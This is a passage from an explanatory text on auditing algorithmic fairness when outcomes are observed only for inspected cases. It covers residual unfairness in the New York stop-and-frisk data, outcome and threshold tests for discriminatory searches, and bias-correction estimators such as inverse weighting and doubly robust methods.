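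They explain this by what they call "disparate benefit of the doubt". Suppose police search members of group a only on strong grounds, and members of group b on weak ones. The innocent people searched in group a will look riskier on paper than innocent members of that group in general. The innocent people searched in group b will look ordinary, or even less risky than average. Estimates from these records of how often a given threshold would catch innocent people will therefore be distorted differently for the two groups.

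The exact condition compares distributions of risk scores among innocent people. For a threshold t, let d(t) be the inspected-case FPR minus the population FPR in the same group. The strong form of the condition requires d to be zero or positive at every threshold in group a, zero or negative at every threshold in group b, and nonzero at some threshold in at least one group. Economists call this ordering of distributions first-order stochastic dominance. Kallus and Zhou proved that, under this condition, no rule that equalises the measured FPRs has a lower population FPR in group b than in group a, and at least one such rule has a higher population FPR in group b. If d is nonzero at every threshold between 0 and 1 in both groups, every such rule that flags some people but not everyone has a higher population FPR in group b.

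To prove this, let f be the equalised FPR, and let t(a) and t(b) be the thresholds that produce it. The population FPR is f − d(t(a)) in group a and f − d(t(b)) in group b, so it is higher in group b by d(t(a)) − d(t(b)). This difference cannot be negative, because d(t(a)) is never negative and d(t(b)) is never positive.

Few institutions are likely to meet the strong condition, because officials who act rationally distort the measured rates of both groups in the same direction. Kallus and Zhou therefore also proved a version with a weaker condition. This condition allows d to have the same sign in both groups, but requires every value of d in group a to exceed every value in group b over some range of thresholds. Any equalised rule whose two thresholds lie in that range is harsher on group b. In the example with a measured FPR of 30%, d is about 27 points in group a and 20 points in group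 b, so the residual unfairness is about seven points.

They illustrated the weaker version with 100,000 simulated loan applicants in two equal groups. Applicants in the disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The simulated lender had approved people at random, with a probability that rose with their creditworthiness. Using only the approved applicants, the researchers then equalised the rate at which a new rule refused people who would repay. Wherever they set that rate between 5% and 42%, the rule refused a larger share of all creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged group than in the other group. Creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group tended to have lower scores, but those the lender had approved were unusually strong, so the rate measured among them understated how many others a strict threshold would exclude.

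Kallus and Zhou summed up their results as "bias in, bias out", meaning that the adjusted model harms the group that past decisions had already harmed. A test in their appendix suggests more caution about which group is harmed. They took records of accepted credit-card customers, split them at the median age of about 32, and hid some customers' outcomes to imitate selection. When they hid the outcomes of customers with the lowest incomes, equalised rules over a range of thresholds disadvantaged the younger group. When they instead hid the outcomes of those with the lowest income per dependant, the rules disadvantaged the older group. The theorems identify which group loses once the score distributions are known, but an auditor who knows only that past decisions were prejudiced cannot deduce it.

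### The New York stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou examined a real case, the "Stop, Question and Frisk" programme, under which New York police stopped people in public on reasonable suspicion of a crime, questioned them and sometimes searched them. Officers made 685,724 such stops in 2011, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's briefing *Stop-and-Frisk 2011* (2012). After each stop, they had to fill in a form with the person's sex, race and age, the place, the suspected crime and the reasons for the stop.

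Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, had already used these forms to predict whether a stop would turn up a weapon. From 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012, they selected the 760,502 in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon. They fitted a logistic regression to the stops from 2009 and 2010 and applied it to those from 2011 and 2012. In 43% of the later stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was at most 1%. Making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimates would have recovered half of the weapons. They also found that stopped Black and Hispanic people were less likely to have a weapon than white people stopped in similar circumstances, which suggests that officers stopped them on weaker grounds. Kallus and Zhou's argument depends on officers giving some groups more benefit of the doubt than others, and this finding independently supports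 that premise.

Goel and colleagues suggested using such a model as a second check on people an officer already wanted to stop. Recorded stops are roughly the right population for that use. Kallus and Zhou considered a more ambitious use, in which the model itself would select people to stop and search anywhere in the city. The relevant population is then everyone in New York, including the people officers walked past, for whom there are no records.

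They fitted a logistic regression to the stop records, using precinct, sex, location and 30 indicators of the reasons for suspicion. They then set thresholds by race in two ways, one to equalise false positive rates and one to satisfy equalised odds. To estimate error rates for the whole city, they weighted each stop by precinct and race, using the 2010 American Community Survey. If Black residents of a precinct made up 2% of the city's population but 1% of the stops, each of those stops counted double. They capped the weights at 10 so that a few stops from rarely policed groups could not dominate the result.

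This table gives their results in the coding used here. A false positive is an innocent person whom the model targets, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with weapons whom it targets.

| | FPR, equal-FPR rule (stops → city) | FPR, equalized-odds rule (stops → city) | TPR, equalized-odds rule (stops → city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% → 11% | 14% → 15% | 80% → 78% |
| Black | 11% → 14% | 14% → 17% | 80% → 85% |
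| Black Hispanic | 11% → 15% | 14% → 19% | 80% → 85% |
| White Hispanic | 11% → 20% | 14% → 22% | 80% → 88% |
| Other | 11% → 16% | 14% → 17% | 80% → 82% |

Among recorded stops, the equal-FPR rule targeted 11% of innocent people in every group. Across the whole city, it would have targeted an estimated 11% of innocent white people, 14–15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. Equalized odds reduced the largest difference in FPR only from nine percentage points to seven. It also left a gap in TPR, targeting 88% of white Hispanic people carrying weapons and 78% of white people carrying them. By both measures, the supposedly fair model would have directed police more readily at the groups they already stopped most.

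### Are stopped people like their neighbours?

Weighting the stop records by precinct and race corrects the mix of places and groups but leaves all other features unchanged. The city estimates therefore depend on Kallus and Zhou's strong assumption that, within each precinct and race, people whom the police had stopped had the same distribution of those features, including the reasons for suspicion, as residents in general.

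The assumption cannot hold for the reasons officers record for stops. In 2011 officers ticked "furtive movements" in 51.3% of stops, "casing a victim or location" in 32.5% and "acting as a lookout" in 18.2%, according to the NYCLU. The assumption implies that about half of all residents move furtively and about a third are casing a victim or location. Most people on the street would give an officer no reason to tick any box, and since officers record at least one reason for each stop, the data contain nobody like them. Weighting cannot fix this failure of overlap, because weights can only change how much the recorded stops count. A model fitted to stops would have to extrapolate to estimate the risk of a person who shows none of these signs.

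Age provides a second test. The NYCLU found that Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 accounted for 41.6% of stops but only 4.7% of the city's population. Black and Latino people of all ages accounted for about 87% of stops and, by the estimate of Goel and colleagues, half of the population. Young males therefore accounted for about 48% of stops of Black and Latino people but only about 9% of the Black and Latino population. Differences between precincts can't plausibly explain this fivefold discrepancy, because young males would have to be close to half of the Black and Latino residents in the most heavily policed areas. Police stopped young Black men 168,126 times that year, but only 158,406 young Black men lived in New York, so some of them appear in the data repeatedly.

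Using residents as the target population creates another problem, because people also spend time outside the precinct where they live. In the Midtown South precinct, which includes Times Square, the number of stops equalled 51.6% of the number of residents, and the NYCLU left the precinct out of its ranking because so many visitors pass through. In one precinct on Manhattan's East Side, Black and Latino people made up 7.8% of residents but 71.4% of the people stopped. That difference may partly reflect discrimination and partly reflect who works or shops there, and weights based on residents cannot separate the two.

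The records of who had a weapon were also incomplete. Officers frisked only 55.7% of the people they stopped in 2011, and they can easily miss a weapon without a frisk. They frisked 57.5% of the Black and Latino people they stopped and 44.2% of the white people. Anyone who counts unfrisked people as unarmed will therefore miss more weapons among white people. The NYCLU's figures cover stops of every kind, and officers probably frisked more often when they suspected a weapon, so the problem may have been smaller in the records Kallus and Zhou used. Goel and colleagues add that some stops, possibly many, were never recorded.

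The results contain a sign of these problems. The estimated FPR for white Hispanic people rises from 11% to 20%, which implies an inspection ratio of about 0.5. This means that innocent white Hispanic people whom the model would target were half as likely to be in the stop data as those it would leave alone. The implied ratio is about 0.75 for Black people and 1 for white people, although ratios should normally be above 1 where suspicion leads to inspection. The ratios are probably low because the weights reduce the influence of heavily policed precincts, where officers stopped many people on slight grounds, and increase that of precincts where officers stopped fewer people on better grounds. The weights do not account for the larger difference between people who attracted an officer's attention and people who did not. Accounting for it might lower the estimated FPR in every group, but its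 effect on the gaps between groups is unknown.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model can meet a fairness criterion on police records but violate it when the mix of precincts and races changes. Its 20% figure is not a credible estimate of how many innocent white Hispanic New Yorkers such a model would have targeted.

### What later work changed

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) is the main challenge to "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth modelled police who can see signs of risk that are not recorded in the data, and who search a person when the estimated chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold. Prejudice lowers the threshold for Black people. They proved that, under these conditions, an algorithm trained on the results of searches assigns lower risk to Black people the more prejudiced the police are against them. They called this "bias reversal".

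Suppose that, among people with identical records in groups a and b, half of each group has a 2% chance of carrying contraband and half has a 10% chance, for an average of 6%. Only an officer on the spot can tell them apart. In group a, police search only the riskier half, and 10% of searches succeed. In group b, prejudice leads police to search everyone, and 6% of searches succeed. An algorithm trained on these searches will rate members of group a as riskier and recommend fewer searches in group b. Its estimate for group a is too high because police didn't search the lower-risk half, while its estimate for group b is correct because police searched everyone, many of them needlessly.

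The result depends on what the algorithm learns to predict. If its developer trains it to predict whom the police search, it will score group b at 100% and group a at 50%, reproducing the prejudice. The same happens to a lesser degree if the developer records everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing, which makes the apparent risk 6% in group b and 5% in group a. Rambachan and Roth proved that both choices pass the bias on.

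They also tested the theory on New York's records, starting from more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013 and keeping those of Black and non-Hispanic white people. To simulate different degrees of prejudice, they deleted the results of half the searches so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of those that remained. They also withheld the officers' stated reasons from the algorithm. As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk when the algorithm was trained on search results, and more did when it was trained on either of the other two labels.

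The same reasoning applies where prejudice leads to fewer observed outcomes. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of judges who hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for release. The Black defendants they release are then less risky than the white defendants they release, and an algorithm will learn this from the records.

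These findings are compatible with Kallus and Zhou's theorems, because the two pairs of researchers made different assumptions and measured different things. Kallus and Zhou interpreted their results mainly for outcomes that are missing at random, in which case a well-fitted risk score is right for everyone and the mistake lies in the error rates used to set the thresholds. Rambachan and Roth assumed unobserved confounding, which makes the score wrong, and they studied predicted risk without adjusting for fairness. Their theorem compares more and less prejudiced police, and they take no position on whether the resulting algorithm is fair. They note that the effect can go either way if the algorithm can neither use race nor infer it from other features. In practice, both mechanisms may operate at once. A developer might train a score on prejudiced searches, which lowers the predicted risk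 for one group, and then equalise error rates on the same searches, which raises the true FPR for that group. Rambachan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had yet to work out how the forces that magnify bias and those that reduce it balance in more realistic settings.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) asked how wrong an audit could be, without trying to predict the direction of the error. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, they reviewed 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods and judged that 85% suffer from selection bias. They then trained models to satisfy various fairness criteria and calculated the largest true gap consistent with the data if some people were missing. For one model that satisfied equalized odds on census income data, they allowed up to 5% of people to be missing and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong. The largest possible gap reached 100 points,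 so the audit could not rule out a gap of any size. Equalized odds was more fragile than a comparison of FPRs or TPRs alone because they scored it by the larger of the FPR and TPR gaps.

These are worst cases, and information about the missing people can narrow them. A lender, for example, knows the group and predicted risk of every applicant it refused. But 5% is a small share of data to be missing in this subject, since the IRS leaves more than 99% of individual returns unaudited. How close a real audit comes to the worst case depends on the institution. In New York's bail courts, where economists could estimate the population rates, the bias was small.

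## Can an auditor avoid the problem by comparing hit rates?

Police know how many people they searched and how many of those searches found contraband, so an auditor can compute each group's hit rate without knowing anything about the people they didn't search. Many audits therefore compare hit rates instead of error rates. If searches of one group find contraband less often, the auditor concludes that officers search that group on weaker evidence. Economists call this the outcome test. The officer's suspicion corresponds to an algorithm's flag, so every search is an inspected flagged case.

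The economist Gary Becker proposed the test in 1957. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) used it to criticise studies of mortgage lending that compared how often banks approved Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. This comparison, called the benchmark test, can mislead when the bank knew something relevant that the researcher does not. Becker argued that researchers should check whether loans to minority borrowers earn more than loans to white borrowers. A prejudiced bank accepts white applicants who are barely profitable but rejects similar Black applicants, so its Black borrowers should be more profitable on average. At equal interest rates, they would default (Y = 1) less often. In policing, prejudice lowers the success rate of searches (the hit rate), whereas in lending it raises the profitability of loans.

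### Why equal standards can produce unequal hit rates

Becker's reasoning is about borderline applicants, but his test uses the average over all borrowers. Suppose the invented tax agency audits every return with at least a 20% chance of understating tax, and estimates that chance correctly. It uses the same threshold for both groups:

| Chance that the return understates tax | Returns in group a | Returns in group b |
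|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 1,500 | 500 |

The agency audits 2,000 returns in each group. It finds 100 + 900 = 1,000 understated returns in group a, a hit rate of 50%, and 300 + 300 = 600 in group b, a hit rate of 30%. The outcome test would suggest that the agency audits group b on weaker evidence, although the threshold is 20% for everyone. The hit rates differ because most audited returns in group a are far above the threshold, while most in group b are exactly at it.

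This problem is called inframarginality. The auditor wants to know the threshold t but observes the average estimated risk r among cases with r ≥ t, which depends on how risk is distributed above t.

Inframarginality can also conceal discrimination. If the agency lowered the threshold to 10% for group a alone, it would audit 1,000 more returns there and find 100 more that understate tax. Group a's hit rate would fall to 37% (1,100/3,000), which is still above group b's 30%, so the test would still indicate discrimination against group b.

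The same difficulty arises in medicine. A higher rate of positive COVID-19 tests among Black patients than among white patients could mean that doctors tested Black patients only on stronger evidence. But *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) points out that infection rates were much higher in Black populations, which could raise the share of positive tests even if doctors applied the same threshold to everyone.

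### Drivers who respond to the police

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) proposed a model in which the average hit rate equals the threshold. Officers prefer to search the kinds of driver most likely to carry drugs, and those drivers respond by carrying drugs less often. In equilibrium, drivers of every kind within a race carry drugs with the same probability, which is just high enough to make a search worthwhile. No driver is far above the threshold, so inframarginality disappears. If prejudice makes officers more willing to search one race, the hit rate for that race will be lower.

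Knowles and colleagues applied the test to nearly 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. They reported that police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black motorists, 32% of searches of white motorists and 11% of searches of Hispanic motorists. They concluded that the results were consistent with no prejudice against Black motorists but suggested prejudice against Hispanic motorists, of whom police had searched only 97.

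The conclusion about Black motorists depends on how police and drivers respond to each other in the model, as Antonovics and Knight (2004) showed in *A New Look at Racial Profiling*. Critics also objected that drivers would need to know their chances of being searched. Persico and Todd replied in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* that the test still works when officers differ in prejudice and drivers differ in what they gain from crime, but drivers in their model still weigh the risk of a search.

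Some evidence from Texas suggests that inframarginality may be small in practice. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found no relation between how often highway troopers searched drivers and how often their searches succeeded. If the troopers who searched more had acted on weaker suspicions, their hit rates should have been lower. Borderline searches may therefore have been about as likely to succeed as the average search, provided that the troopers who searched more were no better at judging drivers.

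### Estimating the threshold itself

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) showed that an auditor cannot infer the threshold from search rates and hit rates alone. In its example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean that police discriminate against red drivers. If guilty blue drivers are easier to tell from innocent ones, the figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers equally well, which would mean that police discriminate against blue drivers.

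One solution, the threshold test, adds assumptions about the distribution of risk. The test assumes that officers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds their department's threshold for that driver's race. It also assumes that, among stopped drivers of each race in each department, this chance follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 defined by two numbers, one for the average and one for the spread. Each number combines an effect of race with an effect of the department.

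This last assumption makes estimation possible. With four racial groups and 100 departments, the data contain 800 search and hit rates, but separate thresholds and distributions would mean estimating 1,200 numbers. Combining the effects of race and department reduces this to 606. A Bayesian model estimates them together and, where data are scarce, uses similarities between departments.

Simoiu and colleagues used 4.5 million traffic stops made by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

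| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is twice as high. For Asian drivers, the hit rate alone suggests discrimination, but the estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers.

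In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%). Under the model, the hit rate was higher because a larger share of Black drivers had a high chance of carrying contraband. The records provide some support for this explanation. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and 52% of such searches statewide succeeded.

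The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only probable-cause searches and excluded those that might reflect a driver's probation status, they estimated thresholds of 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. They also lacked data on the suspected offence. If officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers, they might have had a legitimate reason for a lower threshold.

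### Combining hit rates with search rates

Gaebler and Goel (2025) criticised the threshold test in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* because its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model. Their robust outcome test is meant only to establish which group faces the lower threshold. If police search group b more often than group a but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, the test indicates discrimination against group b. If one group has both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate, the test is inconclusive.

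The test assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the share of group b at a given level of risk, divided by the share of group a at that level, either never falls or never rises as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel expect this to hold approximately when guilty and innocent people are about as hard to tell apart in one group as in the other.

Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint gives a short proof. Suppose that group b's threshold is the same as group a's or higher. If group b is the lower-risk group, the assumption implies that police search it no more often than group a at a common threshold, and a higher threshold can only reduce its search rate. If group b is the higher-risk group, its hit rate is at least as high as group a's at a common threshold, and a higher threshold can only raise it. Group b therefore cannot have both the higher search rate and the lower hit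 rate in either case, so when it has both, its threshold must be lower.

The tax example violates the assumption, because the ratio of group b to group a is 1, 1, 3 and then 1/3 as risk rises. The robust test is still inconclusive in that example because the audit rates are equal. But if 100 of group b's returns had a risk of 20% instead of 10%, the agency would audit 2,100 returns in group b and 2,000 in group a, with hit rates of about 30% and 50%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against group b. It would also give the wrong answer for the red and blue drivers if blue drivers faced the lower threshold.

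It therefore matters how often such cases occur. Simoiu and colleagues, who included Goel, had called the risk distributions in their example "quite ordinary". Gaebler and Goel later examined data on online loans, bail, police searches of pedestrians and law school admissions, and found that the assumption held approximately in all four. In simulations based on these data, the robust test almost always identified the right group when it gave a definite answer. But the loan data included repayment outcomes only for people who had received loans, so the loan check relied on inspected cases too.

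Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel could not check the assumption directly in California, because officers recorded many details only when they made a search. The analysis covers only what happened after a stop, so it does not test whether police discriminated in deciding whom to stop.

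### Missed cases and innocent people

Even a correct comparison of thresholds leaves the error rates unknown. Bayes' rule connects them with precision:

odds(precision) = odds(share of cases with Y = 1) × TPR / FPR.

Suppose 10% of tax returns in group a and 25% in group b understate tax, and an algorithm that flags returns has a TPR of 60% in both groups. If its FPR is 10% in group a and 30% in group b, its precision is 40% in both. If the agency audits flagged returns at random, hit rates equal precision, so they match across the groups even though the algorithm is three times as likely to flag honest taxpayers in group b. If both the TPR and the FPR in group b were halved, the algorithm would miss 70% of understated returns there instead of 40%, but an auditor comparing hit rates would not detect the change because precision would still be 40%.

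The Maryland searches show that innocent people of one race can be searched far more often than others even when hit rates are nearly equal. Black motorists made up 63% of the people searched but, according to a study for the Maryland branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, only 18% of motorists on the road. By these figures, a Black motorist was about seven times as likely as other motorists to have a search that found no drugs. Knowles and colleagues acknowledged that police who maximise drug finds can place unequal burdens on innocent drivers, and proposed a separate definition of fairness, under which drivers who differ only in race are equally likely to be searched.

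Outcome tests may also fail to detect statistical discrimination, the use of group membership to predict the outcome. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, applied the robust test to 10,416 borderline papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and could follow rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the organisers accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, mostly when an online preprint had revealed who the authors were. The test found no evidence in later citations and other outcomes that these papers had faced a higher standard. But if the organisers used an institution's prestige as an accurate guide to quality, borderline papers from both groups would turn out equally good, and the test might not detect the discrimination.

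### The case for predictive parity

Some people nevertheless consider precision a better measure of fairness than error rates. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group a person belongs to. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score used in US courts, defended its product on this ground in 2016, after the news organisation ProPublica reported unequal error rates for Black and white defendants.

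*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, makes a related argument based on the harm mistakes cause. It considers a doctor who believes that leaving a cancer untreated is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy. For a patient with a cancer risk of r, the expected harm is 1 − r with treatment and 4r without it, so the doctor should treat anyone with a risk above 20%. In the paper's example, this rule misses 22% of cancers in women and 43% in men, because a larger share of men's cancers occur in low-risk patients. Equalising these rates would mean treating some men for whom the expected harm of treatment exceeds the benefit, or not treating some women who would benefit.

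This argument is strong when both kinds of mistake harm the same person. In a police search, however, a false positive harms the innocent driver, while a missed weapon may harm other people. Bakalar and colleagues accept that an organisation must first decide how to weigh these interests, and that the right threshold may differ between groups if the harm from mistakes does. A common threshold can also hide discrimination if officials ignore information that would distinguish safe from risky members of one group. Gaebler and Goel give the example of redlining, in which lenders ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

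The argument from costs also supports equal thresholds, which do not guarantee equal precision. The tax agency had hit rates of 50% and 30% with a common threshold, and would need different thresholds to achieve predictive parity. Bakalar and colleagues therefore estimate how common the outcome is among cases scored at the threshold, by fitting a weighted regression to cases on both sides of it. This avoids inframarginality, but it requires the true outcomes of some unflagged cases just below the threshold.

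## How are the rates corrected when the records explain who was inspected?

An agency that has audited some unflagged returns can use them to estimate how many understated returns its algorithm missed, and from that the population TPR and FPR. The standard methods assume that, among returns with the same recorded features, whether a return was audited is independent of whether it was understated (missing at random, Y ⊥ D | X). They also assume that every return had some chance of being audited given those features (overlap, P(D = 1 | X) > 0). Audited returns can then stand in for unaudited ones with the same features.

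Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that data can be used to partly test overlap, but not to directly test whether outcomes are missing at random. A fairness auditor can check overlap by looking for kinds of return that the agency never audits. Directly testing whether outcomes are missing at random would require comparing the outcomes of audited and unaudited returns, and nobody knows the outcomes of the unaudited ones.

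The methods also need the recorded features of the uninspected cases. Tax agencies and lenders keep these on file, but police have no records of the people they did not stop, which is why Kallus and Zhou had to use census data for New York.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 needs only simple arithmetic. Cronin and Vickers apply it to their hypothetical screening programme, in which 500 patients have a scan and doctors biopsy some of them:

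| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Share of biopsies with disease | Estimated patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity (TPR) of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If so, the shares in the fifth column also apply to the patients without a biopsy, which gives the estimates in the last column. The corrected sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%. Of the 383.3 patients estimated to be healthy, 350 had a normal scan, so the corrected specificity is 91% and the FPR is 9%. By these estimates, the scan misses over 40% of cases, far more than the biopsied patients alone suggest, and raises far fewer false alarms.

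If doctors also took age or symptoms into account, the table needs a separate row for each combination of scan result, age and symptoms, and it soon has too many rows to manage. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the table with a logistic regression that predicts disease from the test result and the other features. The regression can use continuous features such as exact age. If all the features are categorical and the regression has a separate term for every combination of them, it gives the same answer as the table.

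### Three estimators

Modern corrections use an outcome model, an inspection model, or both. The outcome model estimates μ(X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that an inspected case with features X has the outcome. If outcomes are missing at random, uninspected cases with those features have the same chance. The inspection model estimates e(X) = P(D = 1 | X), the chance that a case with features X is inspected. In the formulas below, each sum (Σ) is over all cases in one group, and X includes whatever the algorithm uses to set its flag.

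Inverse probability weighting counts each inspected case 1/e(X) times:

TPR = Σ ŶDY/e(X) ÷ Σ DY/e(X).

In the biopsy example, each biopsied patient with an abnormal scan counts as 100/75 = 1.33 patients, and each one with a normal scan counts as 400/40 = 10. The 50 detected cancers then count as 66.7 and the five missed ones as 50, so the TPR is again 57%. The method works because, among all cases with features X, the average of DY/e(X) is e(X)μ(X)/e(X) = μ(X).

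Outcome modelling replaces each case's outcome with its predicted risk:

TPR = Σ Ŷμ(X) ÷ Σ μ(X).

The numerator is the expected number of flagged cases with Y = 1, and the denominator is the expected number of all cases with Y = 1. Dividing both sums by the number of cases gives E[Ŷμ(X)] / E[μ(X)]. Coston and colleagues derived a similar result in this form for lending in 2021. A variant uses the true outcomes for inspected cases and predictions for the rest.

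The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It gives every case the score

m = μ(X) + D(Y − μ(X))/e(X)

and then calculates

TPR = Σ Ŷm ÷ Σ m.

For an uninspected case, the score is the predicted risk. For an inspected case, the estimator also adds the difference between the true outcome and the prediction, multiplied by the case's weight. If the outcome model predicts too much risk for some kind of case, the outcomes of inspected cases of that kind will be lower than predicted on average, and their weights scale up the correction to cover the uninspected ones. For the FPR, the auditor replaces Y with 1 − Y in the weighting formula, μ(X) with 1 − μ(X) in outcome modelling, and m with 1 − m in the doubly robust version.

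The name "doubly robust" refers to a useful property of the score. Write μ̂ and ê for the fitted models and μ and e for the true values. Among cases with the same features, the average of m is μ̂ + (e/ê)(μ − μ̂), so its error is

(μ̂ − μ)(1 − e/ê).

The score's average error is zero if either model is right. If both are somewhat wrong, it is usually small because it is the product of the two models' errors. For example, if the predicted risk is ten points too high and the estimated chance of inspection is a quarter too high (so e/ê = 0.8), the score is off by 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 points on average.

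Ulichney and Coston explain that this matters when auditors use machine learning because flexible models need a lot of data to become accurate, and plain weighting or outcome modelling passes their errors directly into the result. The doubly robust method only requires each model's error to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. For 10,000 cases, that benchmark is about 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about as large as ordinary sampling error. This guarantee holds only if the auditor fits the models on different cases from those used to calculate the final rates, because a model that has memorised its training data can make the result look better than it is.

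*Bias-corrected methods for estimating the receiver operating characteristic surface* (To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari, 2015) reviews the versions of all three estimators that Alonzo and Pepe proposed for diagnostic tests. It warns that the doubly robust estimate of a rate can fall below 0% or above 100%. This can happen because individual scores have no such limits. For example, if a return has a predicted risk of 2.5% and a 2% chance of audit, its score is about 49 if the audit finds an understatement and −1.2 if it does not.

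Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) brought doubly robust estimates of TPR and FPR into fairness evaluation in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They studied risk scores for calls to a child-welfare hotline and asked how likely a family was to be reported again if nobody investigated the first call. That outcome is observed only for calls that staff screened out, so D = 1 here means no investigation. Testing a score on those calls alone can mislead, because staff are more likely to investigate families with a history of abuse. These families have longer records, so a score may separate high from low risk better among them than among the families whose calls were screened out.

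### What happens when a model leaves something out

The invented tax agency shows what each estimator needs. Its algorithm again flags 600 of 1,000 understated returns, for a TPR of 60%. The agency audits a random 80% of flagged returns, a random 20% of unflagged returns with business income, and a random 2% of unflagged returns with only wages.

| Returns | Number | Understated | Audited | Understated among audited |
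|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 600 | 1,200 | 480 |
| Not flagged, business income | 2,500 | 250 | 500 | 50 |
| Not flagged, wages only | 6,000 | 150 | 120 | 3 |

The inspected-case TPR is 480/533, or 90%. Suppose an auditor corrects for whether a return was flagged but not for its type of income. Of the 620 unflagged returns that were audited, 53 (8.5%) understate tax. Applying that share to all 8,500 unflagged returns gives 727 missed cases instead of the true 400, and a TPR of 45%. The correction overshoots because the agency concentrated its audits on the riskier unflagged returns.

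An auditor who uses the type of income in both models gets 60% from every estimator. The table shows what happens when one or both models ignore it:

| Model that ignores type of income | Inverse weighting | Outcome modelling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome model | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Inspection model | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the agency's files did not record the type of income, the auditor would be in the last row whichever estimator they chose. Double robustness helps when one model uses the recorded features poorly, but it cannot correct for a feature that nobody recorded. Ulichney and Coston tested this in simulations by adding a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it. All the methods they compared, including the doubly robust one, became more biased as the variable's influence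 grew.

In a fairness audit, a correction that ignores group membership can be worse than no correction. In the earlier example of two equal groups, the algorithm has a TPR of 60% in both, but the agency audits 5% of unflagged returns in group a and 20% in group b. The inspected-case TPRs are 96% and 86%, a false gap of ten points. Weighting each unflagged audit by 20 in group a and by 5 in group b restores 60% in both. But an auditor who fits one inspection model to everyone will find an audit rate of 12.5% for unflagged returns and give each of these audits a weight of 8. The "corrected" TPRs are then 79% in group a and 48% in group b, which triples the false gap.

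The inspection model is easier to check than the outcome model. Everyone's inspection status is known, so an auditor can test on fresh cases whether the predicted chances of inspection match the actual inspection rates within each group. De-Arteaga and colleagues made this point in 2018 about models of human decisions. An auditor can test the outcome model this way only on inspected cases, although its main use is to predict outcomes for the others.

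With weighting, however, a few cases with a small chance of inspection can dominate the result. Ulichney and Coston compared methods on records from US intensive care units, where the outcome was an abnormal laboratory result and results existed only if a doctor had ordered the test. Weighting alone gave relatively wide confidence intervals, while the doubly robust method was more precise. They estimated the average error of a risk score when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, so their results do not show how precisely the methods would compare TPRs between groups.

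### When the result depends on a few missed cases

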